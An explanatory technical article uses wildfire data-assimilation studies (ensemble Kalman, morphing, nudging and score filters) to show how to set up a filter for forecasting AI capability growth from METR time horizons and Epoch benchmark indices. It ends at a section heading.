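Suppose a fire is moving along a strip of dry grass. The burning zone is 20 metres wide and has a temperature of 1,200 kelvin (927 °C), and everything else is at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The ensemble has two members, with the fire centred at 400 metres in one and at 500 metres in the other.

| Temperature in kelvin | At 400 m | At 450 m | At 500 m | At 600 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
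| Member A | 1,200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Member B | 300 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Average of the temperatures | 750 | 300 | 750 | 300 |
| Fire at the average position | 300 | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |

Averaging the temperatures gives two half-strength fires. If the grass ignites at 670 kelvin, both could flare up when the model resumes. With four members that each put the fire in a different place, the average would have four zones at 525 kelvin, and all of them would go out.

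Suppose a thermal camera shows that the real fire is at 600 metres. The filter can only add multiples of the differences between members. The members don't differ at 600 metres, so the gain there is zero and no reading can start a fire there. At 400 and 500 metres the camera reads 450 kelvin below the ensemble mean. But the covariance between those two points is negative, so the filter can cool one only by heating the other, and the two corrections cancel. The mean keeps its two half-strength fires. The spread still collapses, and with an observation error variance of 10, a square-root filter would pull both members to within 2 kelvin of that mean.

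The same filter works if the state is the fire's position. The mean position is 450 metres and the sample variance is 5,000. If the camera locates the fire with a standard error of 5 metres, *R* is 25 and the gain is 5,000/5,025. The revised mean is then 599 metres, although neither member had a fire beyond 510 metres.

Comparing maps point by point also hides how far the forecast fire is from the real one. *Front shape similarity measure for data-driven simulations of wildland fire spread* (Zhang, Collin and colleagues, 2019) describes a double penalty, in which a misplaced fire counts as an error both where the model put it and where it really is. In the example, a 30-metre miss would score as badly as a 300-metre one.

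### Penalties on unphysical states

In *A wildland fire model with data assimilation*, Mandel, Bennethum and colleagues (2007) first tried to restrain the standard filter. Their model, which they believed was the first wildfire model with data assimilation, calculated temperature and remaining fuel on a grid of 250 by 250 cells, each 2 metres across. They created artificial observations by running a second simulation, whose fire started 100 metres away, and sampling its temperature and fuel every 10 metres. They also shifted the ensemble members at random, because random changes in temperature alone would have left every fire in the same place. The filter then corrected the ensemble ten times, 100 seconds apart.

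Without further constraints, the filter produced spikes of impossible temperature. Penalising extreme values helped little because the false values were not very different from real ones. But the sides of the spikes were much steeper than those of a real fire, so the researchers gave the filter an artificial observation that the temperature gradient at each point equals the gradient in the forecast mean. The smaller the assumed error of this observation, the more strongly it suppresses sudden changes in steepness.

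After ten corrections, the ensemble mean closely matched the target fire. But the result varied from run to run, and in some runs the ensemble never reached the target. The ensemble had fairly few members, and success depended on whether some combination of them resembled the observations.

Mandel and colleagues tested a larger ensemble, with 100 members, over 13 corrections. It moved towards the simulated observations with or without the penalty. The penalty removed the extreme temperatures, but its strength was hard to set and it did little to help the filter track the fire.

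### A filter that moves the fire

The researchers also tried the standard filter with a level-set model, which gives every point a number that is negative inside the burning area, positive outside it and zero at the front. Adding to these numbers moves the front, so the researchers hoped the filter would work, but it still created false fires.

Beezley and Mandel (2007), in *Morphing Ensemble Kalman Filters*, borrowed a solution from image processing. They take one reference fire, *u*₀, and for each ensemble member *u* a program searches for the displacements *T* that best line the two up. It minimises

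‖u − u₀(x + T)‖ + C₁‖T‖ + C₂‖∇T‖

The first term measures the remaining mismatch, and the other two keep the displacements small and smooth. Any difference in intensity that is left after the alignment becomes a residual *r*, so the member can be rebuilt as

u(x) = (u₀ + r)(x + T(x))

The filter corrects *r* and *T* instead of the temperatures, and the program converts the result back into a map. In the example above, if member A is the reference, member B is described by a displacement of 100 metres with no residual. The average of the two members is a displacement of 50 metres, which gives one full-strength fire at 450 metres. The program aligns the thermal image in the same way, so part of the innovation is a distance.

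Beezley and Mandel tested this *morphing filter* with 50 members on a 500-metre square. The simulated observations were a complete temperature map in which the fire was well away from the ensemble's average position, with assumed errors of 50 kelvin in intensity and 5 metres in position. The ensemble moved to the observed fire at the first correction and was still following it after five corrections made three minutes apart. At the edge of the fire, the temperatures were far from Gaussian, but the displacements and residuals were much closer. Unlike the earlier method, the morphing filter did not need extra random perturbations or careful tuning.

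The method needs an image, or at least a dense array of measurements. A single hot sensor shows there is fire at that spot but does little to indicate which way to move the simulated fire. The simulated and observed fires also have to look similar enough for the program to align them. The test included only one fire.

Mandel and colleagues then compared the morphing and standard filters, using 25 members for each and starting the ensemble's fire in the wrong place. They ran the comparison with the temperature model, a level-set model, and the level-set model coupled to a weather model. The coupled model had 875,404 variables. In all three, the standard filter diverged from the simulated observations, and the morphing filter stayed closer to them.

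Using the filter on a real fire requires an observation operator for the camera. *Towards a Real-Time Data Driven Wildland Fire Model* (Mandel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2008) describes one for an infrared camera on an aircraft. The operator estimates the shape of the flames and calculates the radiation from the flames and the hot ground, including what the ground reflects. The physics of radiation made this operator possible, and the researchers checked its images by comparing the energy radiated with independent, published satellite measurements of wildfires.

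### Working with five members

Running dozens of coupled fire and weather simulations takes a lot of computing power. In *Fast Fourier Transform Ensemble Kalman Filter*, Mandel, Beezley and Kondratenko (2010) tried using an ensemble of only five. Five members differ from their mean in only four independent ways, and an ordinary ensemble filter can correct the state only by mixing those four patterns. With five members, the usual form of the morphing filter could not get close to the simulated observations, because no mixture of the members was even approximately right.

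The new version of the filter uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different lengths. If the covariance between two points depends only on the distance and direction between them, the waves are uncorrelated, and the filter can calculate a separate gain for each one, as it would for a single temperature. The filter can then adjust thousands of waves separately, so the revised estimate no longer has to be a mixture of the five members. With this change, the five members ended up around the correct shape of the fire.

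The extra possibilities came from the assumption about covariances, which suited this test because the fuel was the same everywhere. The test also involved only one correction, with artificial data. *Assimilation of Perimeter Data and Coupling with Fuel Moisture* (2012) reports that the Fourier approach can often reduce an ensemble from hundreds of members to 5 or 10. When the filter moves the fire in a coupled model, the winds around it also have to be adjusted, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

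### Nudging a fire front

Zhang and colleagues used nudging on a real fire. They used a Luenberger observer, a control engineering technique that *Neural Operator-Based Nonlinear Nudging for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* presents as a classical form of nudging. The fire was a 15-minute prescribed burn of about three hectares of grass and shrubs in 2012, and an infrared camera recorded it once a second.

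The model tracks a quantity *c* that rises from 0 in unburnt vegetation to 1 in burnt vegetation. If *S* is the speed at which the fire spreads, the nudged equation is

∂c/∂t = S|∇c| − λδ[(y − C_max)² − (y − C_min)²]

The observation *y* is 1 where the camera shows burnt ground and 0 elsewhere. C_max and C_min are normally the averages of *y* inside and outside the simulated burnt area, and the factor δ confines the correction to the simulated front. Suppose C_max is 1 and C_min is 0.2. The bracket is then −0.64 where the front borders ground that has really burnt, so the front moves outwards there. It is 0.96 where the simulated fire has gone too far, so the front moves back. The coefficient λ sets how fast the front moves, and the researchers fixed it in advance at a high value because they trusted the images.

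They deliberately started the simulation from a rough semicircle and gave it one observed front every 60 seconds. The simulated fire spread too slowly on its own, but with nudging it reproduced the position and shape of the real one. When observations were more than 60 seconds apart, the nudged model also forecast the front better than extrapolation from the observations alone.

Besides taking less computation than an ensemble filter, nudging could push each part of the front separately, so it did not need an ensemble whose members could be combined into the right shape. But it acts only along an existing front, so it could not add a second fire started by a flying ember. It also corrected the fire's position but not its speed, so when the nudging stopped after the last observation, the model again followed the equations that had made the fire too slow. Researchers have since combined the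 two methods on the same burn, nudging the front while an ensemble filter estimates the model's parameters.

*Towards Data Assimilation in Level-Set Wildfire Models Using Bayesian Filtering* (2022) applies an ensemble Kalman filter and a particle filter to 90 seconds of overhead film of a controlled burn in Braidwood, Australia. Both filters produce an average fire front for every 10 seconds of film. Unlike nudging, they also show how uncertain that average is, through the fronts of the individual ensemble members.

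Forecasters also nudge the winds that drive a fire. Li, O'Neill and colleagues simulated three prescribed burns from March 2022 in Georgia, United States, in *An investigation of corrective approaches for uncertain winds*. With standard nudging, the typical errors were 71 degrees in wind direction and 1.5 metres per second in speed. Putting the wind measurements into the fire model's starting and boundary conditions reduced these to 63 degrees and 0.5 metres per second. It also captured five of eight smoke peaks that the nudged simulation had missed. This method therefore used the measurements better than nudging did, though an error of 63 degrees is still large.

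### The Ensemble Score Filter

In *Fire-EnSF*, Shi, Wang and Liu (2025) tested the Ensemble Score Filter, which does not assume a Gaussian forecast. Like an AI image generator, the filter starts from random noise and moves each sample in small steps towards more probable states. The direction of each step comes from the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the probability. One part of the score pulls the sample towards a forecast member, and another pulls it towards the observation, more strongly as the noise disappears. The filter estimates the score directly from the ensemble, so it needs no neural network.

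| | Simulated test | Four California wildfires |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Artificial | Real fire perimeters from satellites |
| Ensemble Score Filter | Error far below that of the uncorrected model | Closer to the observed perimeters than the uncorrected model |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | Error only slightly below that of the uncorrected model | Largest burnt area, with irregular outlines |
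| Computing time, Ensemble Score Filter | 0.67 seconds | Under an hour |
| Computing time, ensemble Kalman filter | 3.63 seconds | At least two days |

The test simulated 2,500 variables that doubled at every step, rather than a fire, and each observation was a quarter of the true value plus Gaussian noise. Since this problem is linear, the Kalman filter's poor result probably came from having only 100 ensemble members, which allow 99 independent corrections. Shi and colleagues had also tuned two settings of the score filter against the true values before the comparison.

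The wildfire test ran FARSITE, a model widely used by the US Forest Service, and corrected it every half-day. The maps compare each estimate with perimeters the filters had already used, so they show how closely the filters followed the data, not how well they forecast. Clough, Farguell and colleagues (2025) did compare forecasts in *Enhancing Wildfire and Smoke Forecasting by Integrating Fire Observations*, trying several ways of adding infrared and satellite data to a coupled fire and weather model. The best one improved forecasts most at 24 to 48 hours ahead.

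FARSITE stores the fire front as a list of points, so the state in the wildfire test already consisted of positions. The Kalman filter still failed, because its corrections could put the points out of order and make the outline cross itself. FARSITE then carried that error into the next forecast.

### Two conditions for any forecast

The forecaster should describe the state using variables whose plausible errors are roughly Gaussian. Suppose the position of the 20-metre burning zone has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The point where the forecaster most expects the fire then has only a 16% chance of burning. The temperature at that point has a mean of 443 kelvin and a standard deviation of 329 kelvin, and a Gaussian with those values would put a third of the probability below the temperature of the air. A useful check is to average two plausible states and see whether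 the result is also plausible. The average of two fire positions is plausible, but the average of two temperature maps is not. Averaging two fire outlines gives a plausible outline only if the points on one correspond to the points on the other.

Correction also cannot take an ensemble beyond weighted combinations of its members. The position ensemble in the example could reach 600 metres by extending the difference between its members. The temperature ensemble could not, and more accurate readings would not have helped. Mandel and colleagues observed that once no combination comes close to the data, the data have essentially no effect on the ensemble. The forecaster has to provide for such possibilities beforehand, either in the members or through an assumption like the Fourier filter's.

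Both conditions apply to an AI forecast that is wrong about timing. Suppose a forecaster expects a jump in capability but does not know whether it will come in March or September. If the state is a list of monthly capability levels, averaging the two cases gives two half-sized jumps, which neither case predicts. If the state includes the date of the jump, the average is one full jump in June. But an ensemble that contains only steady growth has no jump to move. On a logarithmic scale, every member is a straight line, and so is every weighted combination of members. If growth speeds up earlier than expected, the filter can raise the line or make it steeper, but cannot bend it. Process noise in the growth rate would let the estimate follow the change after it happened, though the average forecast from then on would still be a straight line. To predict a change in growth rate, the ensemble needs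 members whose growth rates change on different dates.

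## Choosing what to track and how it grows

Anyone building a filter for AI capability must first choose a state (the quantities to track) and a trend model (how those quantities change). Weather forecasters get most of both from the equations of physics. AI forecasters have no such equations, so they have to decide which capability to track, in which models, and how its growth might change.

### Level and growth rate

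The simplest useful state has two parts. The *level*, ℓ, is the base-2 logarithm of the longest 50% time horizon, in hours, that any AI system has reached. The *growth rate*, g, is the number of times this horizon doubles per year. Each unit of ℓ is one doubling, so a horizon of 1 hour has level 0 and a horizon of 8 hours has level 3.

Taking the logarithm of the time horizon turns steady doubling into a straight line and makes the errors closer to Gaussian. In January 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The interval extends 150 minutes below the estimate and 409 above it, but it is more symmetric when measured in doublings, with 0.9 below and 1.2 above.

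A trend model for this state is what statisticians call a local linear trend:

- new g = old g + u
- new ℓ = old ℓ + Δ × new g + w

Here Δ is the time since the last update, in years. The terms *u* and *w* are the process noise, random numbers with mean zero and variances Q_g and Q_ℓ. The term *u* lets the growth rate drift, and *w* lets the level jump without a lasting change in the rate. Both variances should be larger for a longer interval, because more can happen. If both are zero, the model is a straight line.

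A capability index could replace ℓ, with g in points per year. The same equations apply because a steady rise in the Epoch index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The index covers more models, but a horizon in hours is easier to interpret.

If the growth rate were a fixed setting rather than part of the state, new evidence could only shift the trend line up or down. In Cotra's case, even a gain of 1 for the Claude Opus 4.6 result would have multiplied every later forecast on the old trend by only 12/6.5, giving at most 37 hours for the end of 2026. The revised guess of more than 100 hours required faster growth.

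No test measures the growth rate directly, but a filter can infer it from readings of the level, just as the gauge corrected the driver's estimate of fuel consumption. The growth rate is also less sensitive than the level to some errors. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would shift ℓ by 1.2 doublings, but a constant error of this kind would leave g unchanged.

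### Estimates of the doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon doubled about every 7 months in data from 2019 to 2025. Most later estimates are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 131 days for models released since 2023. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal log, recorded METR's next update in February and added a fit to the most recent six months. The last row of the table gives the figure from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

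| Date of estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.7 |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 2.8 |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |
| February 2026 | Since 2023 | 123 days (100 to 149) | 3.0 |
| February 2026 | Last six months | 45.5 days | 8.0 |
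| November 2026 | METR's November update | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

Some of these differences come from the method, not AI. METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 with its old tasks and 131 days with its new ones. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measured slightly different things. A filter that switched between the sets without allowing for this would record faster growth even if AI progress had not sped up.

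The choice of starting date matters even more. In February 2026, fits to overlapping data gave doubling times from 183 days for the whole period to 45.5 days for the last six months. The horizon would grow 256-fold in a year at the faster rate, compared with tenfold at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November. An analyst who drops older models to catch a recent acceleration is informally choosing a large process noise, and accepts the same risk of mistaking a few lucky results for a trend.

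### Calendar time or computing power

In the trend model above, capability grows with time. Since time doesn't itself cause that growth, a forecaster might prefer to tie it to the computing power used for training. The second equation would then multiply g by the increase in the logarithm of computing power instead of by Δ.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) compared the two by *backtesting*, which means using only older data to predict newer results that are already known. They split 38 language models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second group's scores on six benchmarks, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third's scores, and so on.

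They tried three ways to predict a benchmark score. The one-step method predicted it directly from release date or training computation, using an S-shaped curve. The two-step methods first predicted a general measure of capability with a straight line, then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One used the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. The other used PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

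| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best forecasting method in the comparison had the same structure as a filter, with a trend in an unobserved capability and a function that converts capability into a score. But the differences between methods are based on few models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the errors were noisy.

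They then used release date and Elo to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, they predicted 54% with a simple set of tools and 87% with the best available setup. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. They thought the forecasts might be too low because they had left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

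The 87% figure seems to have been somewhat too high. In summer 2025, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put the best SWE-bench score at 75%. In November, Anthropic announced 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining 6-point gap is within this method's 9.5-point error in the backtest.

Computing power has two further drawbacks as the driver. Developers no longer publish it for most leading models, and it would not have predicted the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain that acceleration. A filter based on computing power would still have had to revise how much capability each doubling of computation adds. Calendar time is more practical, provided the growth rate can change.

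### Which models and tasks to include

Forecasting the best that AI can do requires tracking the frontier, but many measurements come from models behind it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 390 minutes, slightly less than the 394 of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 had moved the frontier to about 12 hours that same month, so a filter that treated the GPT-5.3-Codex score as a measurement of the frontier would wrongly show that growth had stalled.

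Using only record-breaking results introduces a different error, because a model can set a record through a lucky measurement. Suppose two models are equally capable and each measurement has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The higher measurement will exceed the true level by 0.28 doublings on average, or about 22%. It is better to include every model and estimate how far each one is behind the frontier, although this adds an unknown for each model.

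The delay before models are released also affects measured growth. METR's time-horizon data covers public models, but developers have stronger ones they have not released. If the delay is constant, public and internal capability grow at the same rate. But suppose internal capability doubles every 4 months and the delay lengthens from 2 to 4 months over a year. Public models then improve by 2.5 doublings that year instead of 3, which gives a doubling time of 4.8 months. The forecaster should consistently track either public or internal capability, or track both and estimate the delay.

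The state also depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data on research tasks inside OpenAI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. Real research is less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. A forecaster interested in research would need a separate level for it, and possibly a separate growth rate.

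### The acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the growth rate has changed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the study with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing some fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

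METR's ratio of 1.9, calculated on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Either the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

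Including unreleased models can change the conclusion about how capability is growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could mean that capability jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise grew at its old pace, but thinks this account is hard to sustain once unreleased models are added.

In a comment, dprkay suggested a compromise in which a jump at Mythos is followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which also fits METR's chart quite well. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster growth begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it. The commenter thought the rate had probably been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached about twice the old one. They said the whole pattern might also be noise, given the large error bars.

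Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not have shown an acceleration even if there was one.

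Growth therefore probably sped up on easily checked tasks, but it is uncertain how large the change was and how much of it was a one-off jump. METR's fitted break gives a single answer by assuming that the growth rate changed once, on a known date. A filter makes the weaker assumption that the rate may change a little at any time, and the forecaster has to specify how much.

### Chance, a jump or an acceleration

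Suppose the estimated growth rate is 2 doublings a year and a new model, measured six months after the last update, has a horizon twice as long as forecast, so the innovation is 1 doubling. The reading has an error variance of 0.25, close to the uncertainty in METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5. After the last update, the error variances were 0.09 for the level and 0.04 for the growth rate, with uncorrelated errors. The table shows how the reading changes the filter's estimates under three assumptions about process noise.

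| Process noise over the six months | Correction to the level | Revised growth rate | Horizon forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.29 doublings | 2.06 a year | 1.27 times the old forecast |
| In the level, variance 0.25 | +0.58 doublings | 2.03 a year | 1.53 times |
| In the growth rate, variance 1 | +0.58 doublings | 2.87 a year | 2.73 times |

For the last row, the variance of the growth rate rises to 1.04. Half a year of growth at this uncertain rate adds 0.5² × 1.04, or 0.26, to the variance of the level, which becomes 0.35. The covariance between the level and the growth rate is 0.5 × 1.04, or 0.52. Dividing the level's variance and the covariance by 0.35 + 0.25 gives gains of 0.58 for the level and 0.87 for the growth rate.

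Without process noise, the filter attributes most of the gap between the forecast and the new measurement to measurement error. With noise in the level, it attributes more of the gap to a real change, but the forecast growth rate stays about the same. With noise in the growth rate, the estimated growth rate rises, and the doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.2.

The level and growth-rate settings in the table predict the new reading with the same uncertainty and make the same correction to the level, so the reading provides no evidence for one over the other. Yet their forecasts for the following year differ by a factor of 1.8. Another reading six months later would help only a little, because the two forecasts for it are 0.42 doublings apart, less than the standard deviation of the measurement error alone. Only a series of readings can distinguish a jump from an acceleration, which is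 also why the disagreement about Mythos is hard to resolve.

Past changes in the growth rate give a rough estimate of the size of the noise. Between METR's estimates of March 2025 and November 2026, the rate rose from 1.7 to 3.3 doublings a year. If random drift produced all of that rise in those 20 months, the variance of the drift was about 0.8 per six months, slightly below the value in the table. But the first estimate is an average over six years and the tasks have since changed, so some of the rise happened before March 2025 or was only an effect of the new tasks. Spreading the rise over three years lowers the variance to 0.44. One change is not enough to estimate a variance with confidence, so a forecaster should publish results for several values.

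### Several trend models in one ensemble

If the growth rate drifts randomly, the average forecast is still a straight line, but some forecasters expect growth to keep speeding up because AI is doing more of the work of AI research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

One way to represent this feedback is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then about 3.2, and infinitely many doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. No real capability can follow that curve to its end, but the curve may describe growth for a while. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve of this general type. That comparison predates most of the evidence for an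 acceleration.

The January 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, would take up a sizable share of spending on computation and so could no longer expand as fast.

A forecaster need not choose just one trend model. Bach and Ghil (2023), in *A multi-model ensemble Kalman filter for data assimilation and forecasting*, extend the weighting rule to several models. For two forecasts x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with error variances P₁ and P₂, and a measurement *y* with error variance *R*, the revised estimate is

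(x₁/P₁ + x₂/P₂ + y/R) / (1/P₁ + 1/P₂ + 1/R)

Every model then starts its next forecast from this combined estimate. Each model has its own process noise, which the filter estimates as it runs, so a less accurate model gets less weight. In the full version the weights are matrices, so a model can have a high weight for one variable and a low weight for another. Bach and Ghil tested the method on Lorenz96, a simple set of chaotic equations that researchers often use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. The method had significantly smaller errors than the best single model or an unweighted mixture.

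The formula assumes that the models are unbiased and that their errors are unrelated. Trend models fitted to the same few AI results would share many errors, so the combined estimate would look more certain than it was. Averaging is also unsuitable when the models are rival explanations, as it was for the two fires. If one model has capability doubling every 7 months and another every 3.5 months, averaging their growth rates equally gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, which matches neither model.

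A forecaster could compare rival explanations using an earlier method that Bach and Ghil describe, in which the filter changes how many ensemble members follow each model according to that model's estimated probability. Suppose 50 members follow the 7-month trend and 50 follow the 3.5-month trend, predicting rises of 0.86 and 1.71 doublings over six months. If the variance of each predicted measurement, including observation error, is 0.35, a measured rise of 2 doublings is 5.7 times as probable under the faster trend as under the slower one. The filter would then assign about 85 of the 100 members to the faster trend.

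This reweighting works only when the models predict different measurements. A third model might follow the 3.5-month trend until some future date and then return to the 7-month trend. Until that date, it makes the same predictions as the model that stays on the 3.5-month trend, so test results cannot shift weight between the two, and their relative weights stay as the forecaster first set them. A year after the slowdown, their forecasts of the time horizon would differ by a factor of 3.3.

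## Relating test scores to capability

A filter needs an observation operator to use a test result. The operator converts a state, such as a time horizon of four hours, into a predicted score. The operator for the infrared camera above a wildfire came from physics. For AI tests, researchers have to assume the operator's shape and fit it to past results.

### Epoch's operator

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

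score = σ(α(C − D))

An AI model with capability *C* has a predicted score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α is small for a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty, because its score climbs slowly as capability grows. The product α(C − D) is the *log-odds* of success, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score *p*. It is 0 at a score of 50%, 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%.

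Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Because most models share some benchmarks with others, the fit can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. The researchers therefore set the zero and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses a different zero and unit, so its values are above 100. A filter has to keep the same convention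 throughout, or its state will jump even when AI capability hasn't changed.

To use benchmark scores in a filter that tracks the time horizon, a forecaster also needs a conversion between the two. Ho and colleagues found that

ln(horizon in minutes) = 3.69C − 4.58

accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. One unit of *C* is thus worth 5.3 doublings. For GPT-5 the formula gives 181 minutes, while METR measured about 137.

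Suppose an ensemble member has a level of 2, meaning a horizon of 4 hours. The conversion gives *C* = 2.73. On a benchmark with *D* = 2.5 and α = 5, the predicted score is σ(1.13), or 76%. If the model actually scores 82%, the innovation is 6 percentage points.

A single number for capability cannot fit every model's scores. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A filter given only programming scores would overestimate the general capability of Anthropic's models, and more programming scores would not correct the error, because successive Claude models probably share this strength.

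### METR's operator

METR uses the same curve but measures difficulty by human completion time. METR gives the probability that a model completes a task as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%) and β is the slope. Each model attempts each of about 230 tasks several times. METR then chooses the *h* and β that make the results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

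A forecaster can treat METR's published horizon as the measurement, which makes the logistic curve part of the instrument. The operator is then trivial, because a state with a horizon of 4 hours should produce a reading of 4 hours. Alternatively, the forecaster can use the pass and fail results directly, so that the operator predicts a success rate for each task. This takes more work but lets the filter account for how few tasks are near the horizon.

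Both ways depend on the shape of the curve. METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the logistic curve, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves gave Opus 4.6 horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 doublings. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used one slope for all models.

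### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The fuller of their two versions also let each task's difficulty lie above or below the curve.

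The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both versions predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincided.

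A filter that assumes a straight line can misestimate capability here. Suppose a model with a horizon of 3 minutes takes a test of 20-minute tasks. With β at 0.6, the straight line predicts a score of 24%. If those tasks are barely harder than 3-minute ones, the model might score 45%. The filter would attribute much of the difference to higher capability and also raise its estimate of the growth rate. Tasks of several hours would later produce errors in the other direction.

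Correctly measured horizons would also cause errors in a filter that assumes steady growth. As capability crossed the flat stretch, a small gain would raise the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, or 3.9 doublings. The filter would treat this as an acceleration and forecast too much growth afterwards.

METR's published horizons largely avoid this problem because a straight line fitted to all the tasks smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. A filter that uses METR's horizons therefore tracks something close to ability, although the minutes on the scale are wrong in places.

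Leading models passed the 30-minute mark long ago, so this stretch matters mainly for old data. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may level off or steepen again among tasks longer than METR's, which went up to 30 hours. A filter with a straight-line operator would then show an acceleration or slowdown caused by the tasks rather than the models. An ensemble filter could use a curved operator just as easily, but nobody can fit the curve for week-long tasks until several models have attempted enough of them.

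### Estimating human times from AI results

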